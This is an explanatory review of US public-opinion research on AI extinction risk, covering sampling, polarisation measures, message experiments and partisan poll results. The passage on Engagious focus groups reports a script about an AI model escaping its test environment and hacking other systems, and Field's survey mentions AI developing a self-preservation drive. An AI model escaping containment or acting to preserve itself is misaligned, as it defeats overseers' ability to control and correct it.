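# Public opinion research on AI risk and how study design can measure or reduce polarisation

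## What is studied, and who disagrees with whom

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from humanity. Specialists disagree widely about how likely this is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters, academics and campaign groups have since asked the public about the same risk and tested which arguments change people's answers.

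In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that policymakers can use opinion research to write rules that answer public concerns, that civil society groups use it to argue more effectively, and that surveys pick up effects of AI on people's lives that other statistics miss. The overwhelming majority of surveys in a database used for the review were designed to describe US adults as a single group. An average for the whole group is easy to report, but it can hide a split in opinion. If the average worry is 5 on a ten-point scale, everyone may have answered 5, or half may have answered 1 and half 9.

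### Three separate disagreements

People who speak of a divide over AI may have any of three in mind.

Pollsters report the divide between parties more readily than any other. The divide is small on the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI is advancing too quickly. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue", but they found that the parties differed on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. The size of the party gap therefore depends on which question about AI a pollster asks.

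Another disagreement is between people who worry that AI could cause extinction and people who doubt it. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, and 111 of them rated their agreement with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool: they thought that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters still overlap, since more than three quarters of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship programme Field belonged to. The study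 is therefore useful for seeing which beliefs tend to go together, but it is a poor guide to how many experts hold each set.

Another disagreement is between people who stress future catastrophe and people who stress present harms, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy and damage to children. They disagree about priority, which is easy to mistake for doubt about the risk. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection among people who rejected the 2023 statement, given by 36% of them, was that other problems matter more, particularly climate change. Someone can give that answer and still think the risk is real. Campaigners also disagree about which concerns to stress. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, and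 that concern rises when the subject is work, relationships or mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) combines the two in one argument, with a script that starts with jobs, data centres and children and turns to catastrophe later.

These disagreements divide people into different groups. A Republican might want chatbots kept away from children and think of human extinction from AI as fiction. She agrees with most Democrats about the pace of AI, disagrees with the signatories of the 2023 statement about extinction, and agrees about priorities with the people who put present harms first. A survey that records only her party and her general level of concern will miss most of this.

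### Four meanings of polarisation

"Polarisation" is just as loose a word, and four of its meanings recur in this field.

Issue polarisation means that opinions on one question gather into distant groups. The Hoover Institution's *Has the American Public Polarized?* gives the standard definition, which is that "the middle loses to the extremes". For example, opinion on AI extinction would be polarising if people who once called it "somewhat likely" moved in roughly equal numbers to "certain" and "impossible".

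Sorting means that opinion on a question lines up with party or another identity, whether or not opinions have moved further apart. If the same number of Americans feared extinction from AI next year as this year, but nearly all of them were now Democrats, opinion on AI would have sorted without polarising. The Hoover Institution's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* argues that this has happened in US politics generally, and that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have largely disappeared while the public as a whole has not moved to the extremes. Other political scientists disagree, and *Affect, Not Ideology*, by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, describes a continuing dispute between "maximalists", who think partisans' policy views have grown more extreme, and "minimalists", who see mostly sorting. The distinction matters to anyone hoping to narrow a gap over AI, because after sorting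 there are still people in the middle to reach, even if neither party does much to accommodate them.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and how warmly they feel towards the other, with each usually rated from 0 to 100. A supporter of a pause in AI development who rates fellow supporters at 80 and people who want to speed up at 30 scores 50, however far apart the two sides' policies are. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other rose from about 23 points in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because people came to dislike the other party more. They also stress that dislike can grow while policy differences shrink. Affective polarisation is beginning to appear in the debate over AI,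 where Field noticed people online using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults.

A perception gap is the difference between what one group thinks another believes and what the other group says it believes. If AI enthusiasts guess that 70% of people worried about AI want to ban it outright, but 20% do, the gap is 50 points. In *The Perception Gap*, Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) asked 2,100 Americans to estimate what share of the other party agreed with a set of political statements. On average, Democrats and Republicans thought that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did. They acknowledge that the choice of statements affects this figure. In a later study, described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity*, participants guessed the answers of 20 imaginary members of a party, one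 by one. They badly underestimated how varied the answers would be, but did not significantly exaggerate how extreme the average member was.

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities came close to measuring a perception gap on AI. Its respondents guessed, on average, that 18% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, while 9% actually said so. But the guesses were about the whole public, so they don't show whether worried people and doubters misjudge each other's views. Testing that would have required asking each group about the other.

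### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

All these quantities come from samples, and researchers draw samples in three main ways.

To build a probability panel, pollsters start from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as the US postal service's file of home addresses, pick addresses at random and invite the people who live there to take surveys regularly. An opt-in panel gathers volunteers through advertisements, reward sites and sign-up pages, and the pollster then fills quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. A self-selected audience is whoever responds to an open invitation. YouGov assembled one when it had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,100 US adults what they would tell the heads of AI companies, and it said the group was not nationally representative. Such responses are useful for learning how people argue but can't reliably estimate how many hold a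 view. Among the studies whose recruitment Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

Weighting corrects a sample whose mix of people differs from the population's. Suppose graduates are 35% of adults but 50% of a sample. The pollster restores the correct proportions by counting each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. This works to the extent that the graduates who took part think like those who did not, which weighting cannot guarantee. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, all weighted the same way, with official statistics on 28 measures. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For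 adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points.

Much of the trouble comes from people who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents, and 18% of them claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. The findings of polls on extinction often depend on shares of about that size, so careless answers could make up a large part of a small "yes" share.

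Bogus respondents can also blur a party gap. Mercer found signs that they tend to say they voted for the winner, which in that survey meant Donald Trump. If they then agree with whatever they are asked next, Trump voters will seem more likely to answer "yes" to every question than they really are. Probability panels have a different weakness, which is that politically engaged people are more likely to join them. As a result, all three in the Pew comparison overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Engaged people probably know their party's line better than most, so these panels may make the parties look somewhat further apart than they are.

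### What random assignment adds

Even a perfect sample shows only which opinions go together. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who thought extinction more likely were also more in favour of pausing some AI research. That belief may have led them to support a pause, or a general distrust of technology companies may have led them to both opinions.

An experiment can tell these apart. A computer randomly chooses who sees a message, so the people who see it and those who do not are alike on average in everything else, including their distrust of technology companies. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. The gap between the two groups' mean answers is the message's average effect.

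An experiment that randomly assigns messages to members of an opt-in panel can show that a message changed the minds of the people who read it, but because the panel isn't a random sample, the change might be larger or smaller in the country as a whole. A study with neither random assignment nor random sampling can show much less. Engagious, for example, ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August it told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, an episode named after the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, and Engagious reported "a sizable persuasive effect". But the August script also openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced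 the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Because no group was randomly assigned to hear the old script in the same week, the effect could be due to any of these changes or to the particular people in the room.

### From one broad survey to message testing

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early and unusually broad survey of US opinion on AI for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people in June 2018, selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population, and weighted the results. Zhang and Dafoe published the survey in January 2019. They said they ran it because public sentiment had shaped American disputes over immigration, trade and climate change, and they expected the same for AI.

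Zhang and Dafoe found 41% in favour of developing AI and 22% against. When asked about machines able to do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human, 12% expected an "extremely bad" outcome, possibly human extinction. Democrats were somewhat more supportive of developing AI than Republicans of similar age, education and income, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In an experiment, Zhang and Dafoe showed respondents a nationalist message, an account of the dangers of an arms race with China, or an appeal to common humanity, and compared them with a control group. The arms-race account slightly lowered support for military investment in AI. The other two messages had no measurable effect. Zhang and Dafoe had preregistered the analysis, meaning that they committed to it before examining the data, so they could not change it afterwards to get a more striking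 result.

Extinction became a central topic of AI polling in spring 2023. An open letter calling for a pause in some AI development prompted a round of surveys, including a Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 adults. The statement on extinction followed in May, and pollsters could then ask the public whether they agreed with it. In Rethink Priorities' research, 59% did.

By 2025 and 2026, much of the new research had shifted from measuring what people think about AI to testing what would change their minds. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* measured voters' agreement with rival statements about AI. When shown the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. The largest effort, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability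 Crisis* (2026) by the political research firm Blue Rose Research, draws on experiments with more than 1,000 short videos on AI and other topics.

### Who runs the studies

Universities and government bodies mostly want to describe opinion, and they are more likely than others to repeat a question over the years, which is the only way to see a split grow. Britain's government asked about AI in a regular survey from 2019 to 2022. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comparable American series. Companies also run polls, and sometimes have a product to promote. YouGov, for example, ran its AI interviews on technology that it also uses in a commercial service.

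Advocacy groups publish polls to persuade people, though they often hire professionals to do the fieldwork. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) presented its findings with a call for Congress to legislate, and stressed that voters of all parties are more worried than excited about AI. A group that lobbies both parties has good reason to look for agreement between them and little reason to publish a question on which they split. The numbers may be sound, but a reader still needs to check which questions the group asked and which answers it left out of the press release.

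Blue Rose's slides show how hard that can be. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises them for loaded questions, such as one that asks people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. The complaint is fair, since that question packs several issues into one. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who think superhuman AI would be mostly harmful and burying an even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). But each side chose the number that suited it. Both figures are on the same slide, next to a third result that ITIF leaves out, in which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

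A sponsor's aim can also determine what counts as success. Blue Rose scored its videos by how much they raised support for Democrats. A video that made Democrats and Republicans equally worried about AI but changed no votes would score zero, while one that tied the issue to a single party could score near the top.

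## How polarisation of opinion is measured

Researchers use many different measures to summarise the polarisation in a set of survey answers as one number, and these measures can rank the same two publics in opposite orders. Suppose a pollster asks two publics how worried they are about AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. In Public A, half the people answer 2 and half answer 6. In Public B, the answers are split equally among 1, 3, 5 and 7. The average is 4 in both. Most people would probably call A more polarised, because it consists of two camps with nobody between them, while B has people all along the scale.

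### Spread and clustering in a whole public

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Everyone in A is 2 points from the mean, so the variance is 4. In B, half the people are 3 points away and half are 1 point away, so the variance is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. By this measure B is more polarised, because squaring gives extra weight to the people at 1 and 7.

Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, argue that a measure of polarisation should rise when people move away from the centre, and also when people on the same side of the centre move closer together. Turning B into A only moves people on the same side closer together, as the people at 1 and 3 meet at 2 and the people at 5 and 7 meet at 6. The measure should therefore rise, but variance falls. Lee and Sobel's index measures how far people would have to move to reach the end of the scale on their side, so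 a lower score means more polarisation. If an analyst squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, A scores 1 and B scores 1.41. If the analyst averages the distances without squaring them, both publics score 1.

The bimodality coefficient is meant to detect two peaks in the answers:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient combines skewness, which measures how lopsided the answers are, with kurtosis, which measures how much weight lies in the extremes compared with the overall spread. A flat distribution scores about 0.55, and analysts usually take a higher score as a sign of two or more peaks. A scores 1, the maximum, and B scores 0.61, so this time the ranking is correct.

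But the coefficient does not depend on how far apart the camps are. Public A would still score 1 if its members were at 3 and 5. When there are only two answers, the coefficient does not depend on the relative sizes of the camps either. A public with 95% of people at 1 and 5% at 7 would also score 1, although nearly everyone in it agrees. Answers about extinction often form a lopsided distribution with one peak. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested the coefficient on artificial data and found that it often classifies such distributions as strongly bimodal.

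The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published an index in 1994 that takes account of both distance and group size. They designed it for incomes, on the theory that people feel more hostile towards others who are further away, and more so when many people share their own position. Adding up this hostility over every pair of groups gives:

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) πⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

πᵢ is the share of the public in group i, yᵢ is the group's position, and α sets how much extra weight large groups get. With α = 1, the people at 2 in A contribute 0.5² × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 and the people at 6 contribute the same, so A scores 1.0. In B, every pair of groups contributes 0.25² × 0.25, or 1/64, times the distance between them. The distances add up to 40 when each pair is counted in both directions, so B scores 40/64 = 0.625.

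The result depends on α, which the analyst chooses. With α = 0, the index is 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B, so B ranks higher, as it does with variance. A scores higher only when α is above about 0.32. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Combining 1 and 3 into "low worry" and 5 and 7 into "high worry" would produce two groups averaging 2 and 6, and B would then score 1.0, the same as A. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, developed a version for smooth distributions that doesn't require drawing groups, and added methods for checking whether a difference between two populations is more than sampling noise.

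One way to compare measures of polarisation is to test them against expert ratings. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, showed 15 histograms to researchers who study polarisation and used ratings from 58 of them. When the researchers explained their ratings, 77% mentioned clustering, 43% extreme positions, 39% distance and 16% groups of similar size. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation (the square root of variance) typically differed from the average rating by 28 points and the Esteban-Ray index with α = 1 by 14. A new index differed by 8, but it had an advantage because Koudenburg and colleagues chose its weights to fit those same ratings.

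One index of polarisation counts only pairs of people on opposite sides of a neutral midpoint. This suits a question about supporting or opposing a pause in AI development, but it works less well for a worry scale that starts at "not at all worried", because people in the middle of that scale are moderately worried, not neutral. *SimPol* (2026), a study of political beliefs in European countries, cites a list of nine senses of polarisation and treats the measures as complementary, which seems wise. If pollsters publish the full distribution of answers, readers can check any of these measures.

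### Gaps between parties

None of these measures uses any information about party. The opinion gap does, and it is simply one group's average minus the other's. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation within the groups, which lets them compare a question on a 7-point scale with one on a 100-point scale:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation within groups

The drawback is that d can grow while the party averages stay the same, because it also rises when members of each party come to agree more among themselves. For example, a gap of 1 point gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2, and a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 1.

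Two other measures also use the spread of answers within each party. Overlap is the proportion of the two parties' distributions that coincides, calculated by adding up the smaller of their shares at each point on the scale. The share of variance that party explains is the variance between the party averages divided by the total variance.

Public A shows how these differ from measures of polarisation. Suppose it has two parties of equal size. In the mixed version, half of each party is at 2 and half is at 6. In the partly sorted version, three quarters of one party is at 2 and three quarters of the other is at 6. In the fully sorted version, all of one party is at 2 and all of the other is at 6.

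| Measure | Mixed | Partly sorted | Fully sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party gap, in points | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Party gap, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.15 | Undefined (no spread within parties) |
| Overlap of the parties | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Variance that party explains | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Variance of the whole public | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Esteban-Ray index (α = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The public is equally polarised in all three versions, and only the sorting changes. This matters most when pollsters follow a gap over time. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) point out in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* that people may get better at working out which party is closest to their views and switch to it. The party gap on AI could then grow from 0 to 4 without anyone changing their mind about AI. A pollster can rule this out by interviewing the same people again and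 grouping them by the party they supported at the start.

The choice of measure has affected conclusions about US politics. *Mass Polarization* (Lelkes, 2016) applied both the bimodality coefficient and a measure of overlap to survey data from 1972 to 2012. The bimodality coefficient showed that the public as a whole had not split into liberal and conservative camps, while the overlap measure showed that Democrats and Republicans had less in common than before.

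Overlap is also easy to explain to people who don't know what a standard deviation is. BYU News' *Voters in red states and blue states virtually the same* describes research by Matthew Levendusky and Jeremy Pope, who calculated the chance that a random resident of a Republican-voting state is more liberal than a random resident of a Democratic-voting one. It was 46% on economic issues and 51% on social issues, where 50% would mean no difference. Party gaps in opinion on AI can be expressed the same way. Zhang and Dafoe found a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation in support for developing AI. If both parties' answers followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 92%, and a random Democrat would be more supportive than a random Republican 56% of the time.

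Neither overlap nor explained variance can show how far apart two parties are once their answers no longer overlap. If all Democrats answered 4 and all Republicans answered 3, overlap would be 0% and party would explain 100% of the variance, just as if all Democrats had answered 7 and all Republicans 1.

Young and colleagues use an algorithm to sort people by their answers instead of by party, forming the two groups whose members' answers are most alike. They then measure the distance between the groups, the spread inside each one, and how equal they are in size. On the worry scale, the two groups are centred at 2 and 6 in both A and B. But the average person is at their group's centre in A and 1 point away from it in B, so A is more polarised. In US data, Young and colleagues found that polarisation rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the groups moved apart from 2008 to 2020. The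 method suits AI, where the deepest disagreement may be between people who expect a catastrophe and people who doubt it, whatever their party. However, the algorithm always finds two groups, even if opinion has a single peak, so the distance between them is not by itself evidence of two camps.

### Feelings and guesses about the other side

Affective polarisation is the difference between how warmly people rate their own side and how warmly they rate the other, so it can fall because they feel warmer towards the other side or colder towards their own. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 US adults talked to an AI chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. The baseline was conversations with an agreeing chatbot from the person's own party. Affective polarisation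 was 5.3 points lower when a chatbot from the other party agreed, mostly because people felt warmer towards that party. It was 3.1 points lower when a chatbot from their own party disagreed, but mostly because they felt colder towards their own party. Few people who want to reduce division would consider the second result a success, so studies should report both ratings as well as the difference.

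Participants' own positions on the issue barely moved in either case. A fall in affective polarisation is therefore not evidence that opinions have come closer, and researchers who hope to reduce both affective polarisation and differences of opinion on AI need to measure each.

Asking how warmly people feel towards each side may also be too simple. Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, use nine questions to measure "othering" (seeing opponents as alien), aversion (disliking them) and moralisation (seeing them as bad people). They found that these three attitudes relate differently to outcomes such as support for political violence. In studies of AI, researchers also have to establish what the sides are. Questions about Democrats and Republicans don't measure how people who want to pause AI feel about people who want to speed it up. Many people have probably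 never thought of themselves as being on a side about AI.

Researchers have to calculate the perception gap separately for each group, as its average guess about the other group's attitudes minus that group's true average, because one group may understand the other much better than the other understands it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), by Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, Democrats misjudged Republicans' attitudes to green consumption by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' by 0.24. Averaging the guesses can also hide mistakes. If half of the people worried about AI place the doubters 2 points too high on the worry scale and half place them 2 points too low, the perception gap is zero even though every guess is wrong. The average absolute error, which ignores direction, is 2 points.

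### Measuring a change

A gap between groups in a single poll may have existed for years. To find out whether a message widens or narrows that gap, researchers need to know how the message affects each group.

Suppose that an experiment divides people into worried and sceptical groups by their answers to an earlier question, then randomly shows a message to half of each group. Among those who did not see it, the worried average 6.0 on the 7-point scale and the sceptics average 3.0. Among those who did, the worried average 6.4 and the sceptics 2.8. The message therefore raised worry by 0.4 in one group and lowered it by 0.2 in the other. If the groups are equal in size:

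average effect = (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = +0.1

gap effect = 0.4 − (−0.2) = +0.6

The message widened the gap from 3.0 to 3.6, but a report that gave only the average effect would show only that it made people very slightly more worried. The average effect also depends on the size of each group. If sceptics made up 80% of the public, it would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, and the message would seem to reassure people, even though the gap effect would still be +0.6.

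Researchers should sort people into groups before showing them the message. If they sorted people by their answers afterwards, sceptics the message had persuaded would count as worried, and the sceptical group would appear to have resisted the message.

Researchers usually estimate the gap effect with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's answer:

worry = b₀ + b₁ × message + b₂ × worried group + b₃ × (message × worried group)

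The message variable is 1 for respondents who saw the message and 0 for those who did not, and the group variable is 1 for the worried group and 0 for sceptics. In the example, b₀ is 3.0 (sceptics who did not see the message), b₁ is −0.2 (the effect on sceptics), b₂ is 3.0 (the original gap) and b₃ is 0.6 (the gap effect). Testing b₃ directly takes many more respondents than testing an average effect, which tempts researchers to take a shortcut. They test the message in each group separately and, if the effect is statistically significant in only one, conclude that the message affected the groups differently.

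An effect that is significant in one party but not in the other does not show that the parties responded differently. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot that represented the other party made people more willing to talk to a real opponent. The effect was significant among Republicans but not among Democrats. When they compared the two effects directly, the effect on the odds was 1.33 times as large for Republicans, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 2.20. The data are compatible with a larger effect on Republicans, equal effects, or a somewhat larger effect on Democrats.

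The ends of the scale can also create a gap effect. People who average 6.0 can rise by at most 1 point, while people who average 3.0 can rise by 4. If a message frightened everyone into answering 7, the gap would vanish, although those who were already worried might have become far more worried than the scale can record.

### Probabilities of extinction

All these problems get worse when pollsters ask for a probability. Suppose 100 people are asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and 55 say 1%, 20 say 5%, 15 say 10% and 10 say 50%. The median answer is 1% and the mean is about 8%. The ten people who said 50% account for more than half of the mean and about 86% of the variance. Koudenburg and colleagues warn that when most answers lie near one end of a scale, a few at the other end have a large influence on the standard deviation. The bimodality coefficient is also misleading,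 because it is 0.94, close to the maximum, even though the number of people giving each answer falls steadily as the probability rises.

People also tend to give round numbers. Someone whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% may answer 5% both times, which hides the change, while a small change that crosses from one round number to the next looks large. An answer of 50% is ambiguous because it can mean even odds or "I have no idea". Rounding also creates apparent groups where there may be none. If everyone between 8% and 12% says 10%, the Esteban-Ray index counts them as a single group, and a test for peaks in the distribution may find one at every round number. How much people round probably depends partly on whether they type a number or move a slider.

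The hardest choice is between percentage points and log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Whether a message appears to polarise opinion can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a message moves doubters from 1% to 2% and worried people from 40% to 50%. In percentage points, the doubters moved by 1 and the worried by 10, so the gap between them grew from 39 to 48. In log odds, the doubters moved by 0.70 and the worried by 0.41, so the gap shrank from 4.19 to 3.89.

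There is a good argument for measuring polarisation in log odds if the aim is to learn how people respond to evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both hear the same warning, and both think it is twice as likely to be given if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each should double their odds, which moves the first person to about 2% and the second to about 57%. Although they interpreted the evidence in the same way, the gap between them grows from 39 to 55 percentage points, while in log odds it stays the same.

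Percentage points are better if the aim is to predict what people will support. A move from 0.01% to 0.1% is large in log odds, but a person whose estimate rises that much probably still thinks extinction from AI is too unlikely to deserve a law. The choice of scale can decide the conclusion, so it belongs in the preregistered plan. If the gap moves in the same direction on both scales, the finding is much more convincing.

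Another defect of log odds is that they are infinite at 0% and 100%. Some people answer 0%, so analysts have to replace that answer with a small number. If 30% of sceptics say 0%, replacing those answers with 0.01% instead of 0.1% lowers the sceptics' average log odds by 0.69, about as much as if every sceptic had halved their estimate. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing the share of each group that gives an answer above some threshold, such as 10%, but this misses any movement that doesn't cross the threshold.

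## What polls show about divisions over AI risk

Democrats and Republicans in the United States differ little in how worried they are about AI in general. They differ more over whether the government regulates it enough, and most over which politicians should be in charge. Some polls from September 2026 found much wider gaps in worry. The parties may have begun to divide, or the pollsters may just have asked different questions. The fairest way to tell is to compare answers to a question that the same pollster has asked more than once in the same words.

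### General concern

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from a probability panel and grouped independents with the party they lean towards. In 2023, the figures were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, a gap of 13 points. In 2021, 31% of Democrats and 37% of all adults were more concerned, which implies a Republican figure in the mid-forties and a gap of about the same size.

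This gap closed with little change in the national average. The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025, because a 9-point fall among Republicans offset a 5-point rise among Democrats. It was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey with the same questions in two waves. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. In the spring, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years. In the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans did. The margin of error on a party gap is about 7 points for groups of this size, so neither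 gap is clearly different from zero. The two parties' summer answers overlap by 93%.

The Annenberg answers also don't suggest that the public as a whole is splitting into camps. The most common answer in both waves was that AI's good and bad effects will be equal. Excluding people who weren't sure, the variance of answers on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) was 1.42 in the spring and 1.43 in the summer.

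The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 found an even smaller party gap. When Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked how risky AI will be for society, 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Eom and colleagues describe the results as similar to their 2022 survey, but they print no 2022 figures alongside the new ones, so readers can't calculate whether the gap changed.

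Rethink Priorities found a clearer difference in Pulse, a repeated survey of how much people worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society. In the second wave, conducted from February to April 2025 with about 5,600 respondents, Democrats worried more than Republicans, and independents fell in between. A few months later, Pew found similar levels of concern in both parties. The two results are compatible because Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited, while Pulse measures worry alone. Someone who is very worried and equally excited counts as highly worried in Pulse but not as "more concerned than excited" in Pew's series.

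Worry about AI barely changed between the first wave of Pulse, in July to September 2024, and the second. Rethink Priorities estimated a 51% chance that a random adult from the second wave would be more worried than one from the first, where 50% would mean no change. The figure was 59% in a comparison with an April 2023 survey.

Two polls from September 2026 show far wider gaps. In a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A few days later, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing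 too fast*, 2026).

Neither result is directly comparable with the earlier ones. Democrats and Republicans can differ on whether the risks are "very serious" and still broadly agree that they are serious. If, for example, another 30% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had called the risks somewhat serious, combining the two answers would shrink the gap from 24 points to 9. On the pace of AI, the AP-NORC poll found a 22-point gap, while a separate 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist* found a small one. The two pollsters used different samples and different questions.

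### Fear of extinction

People who worry about AI may be thinking of jobs, privacy or electricity bills, so general worry is a poor measure of how many fear extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll that month, reported in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

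These figures show that most Americans are familiar with the idea, but not how likely they think it is or what they imagine happening. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Losing control of AI, the fear that drives much of the expert debate, is therefore the less common of these two worries among the public.

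In the second wave of the Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities asked about half of the respondents to rate their agreement with several positions on AI from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). A statement that AI poses severe dangers averaged 1.2, and agreement rose steadily from Republicans to independents to Democrats. A statement about present-day ethical problems such as bias and privacy averaged 1.4 and showed the same pattern. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other, so the public shows little of the division between advocates who stress catastrophe and those who stress present harms.

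Democrats take the danger of AI more seriously than Republicans do, but Labow reports that similar shares of each party said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government. About eight in ten of all adults said this, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

### Rules, and trust in the people who make them

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, but the Democratic majority is much larger. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said that it had done too much. Most of the gap is because more Republicans than Democrats (31% compared with 12%) thought the amount was about right.

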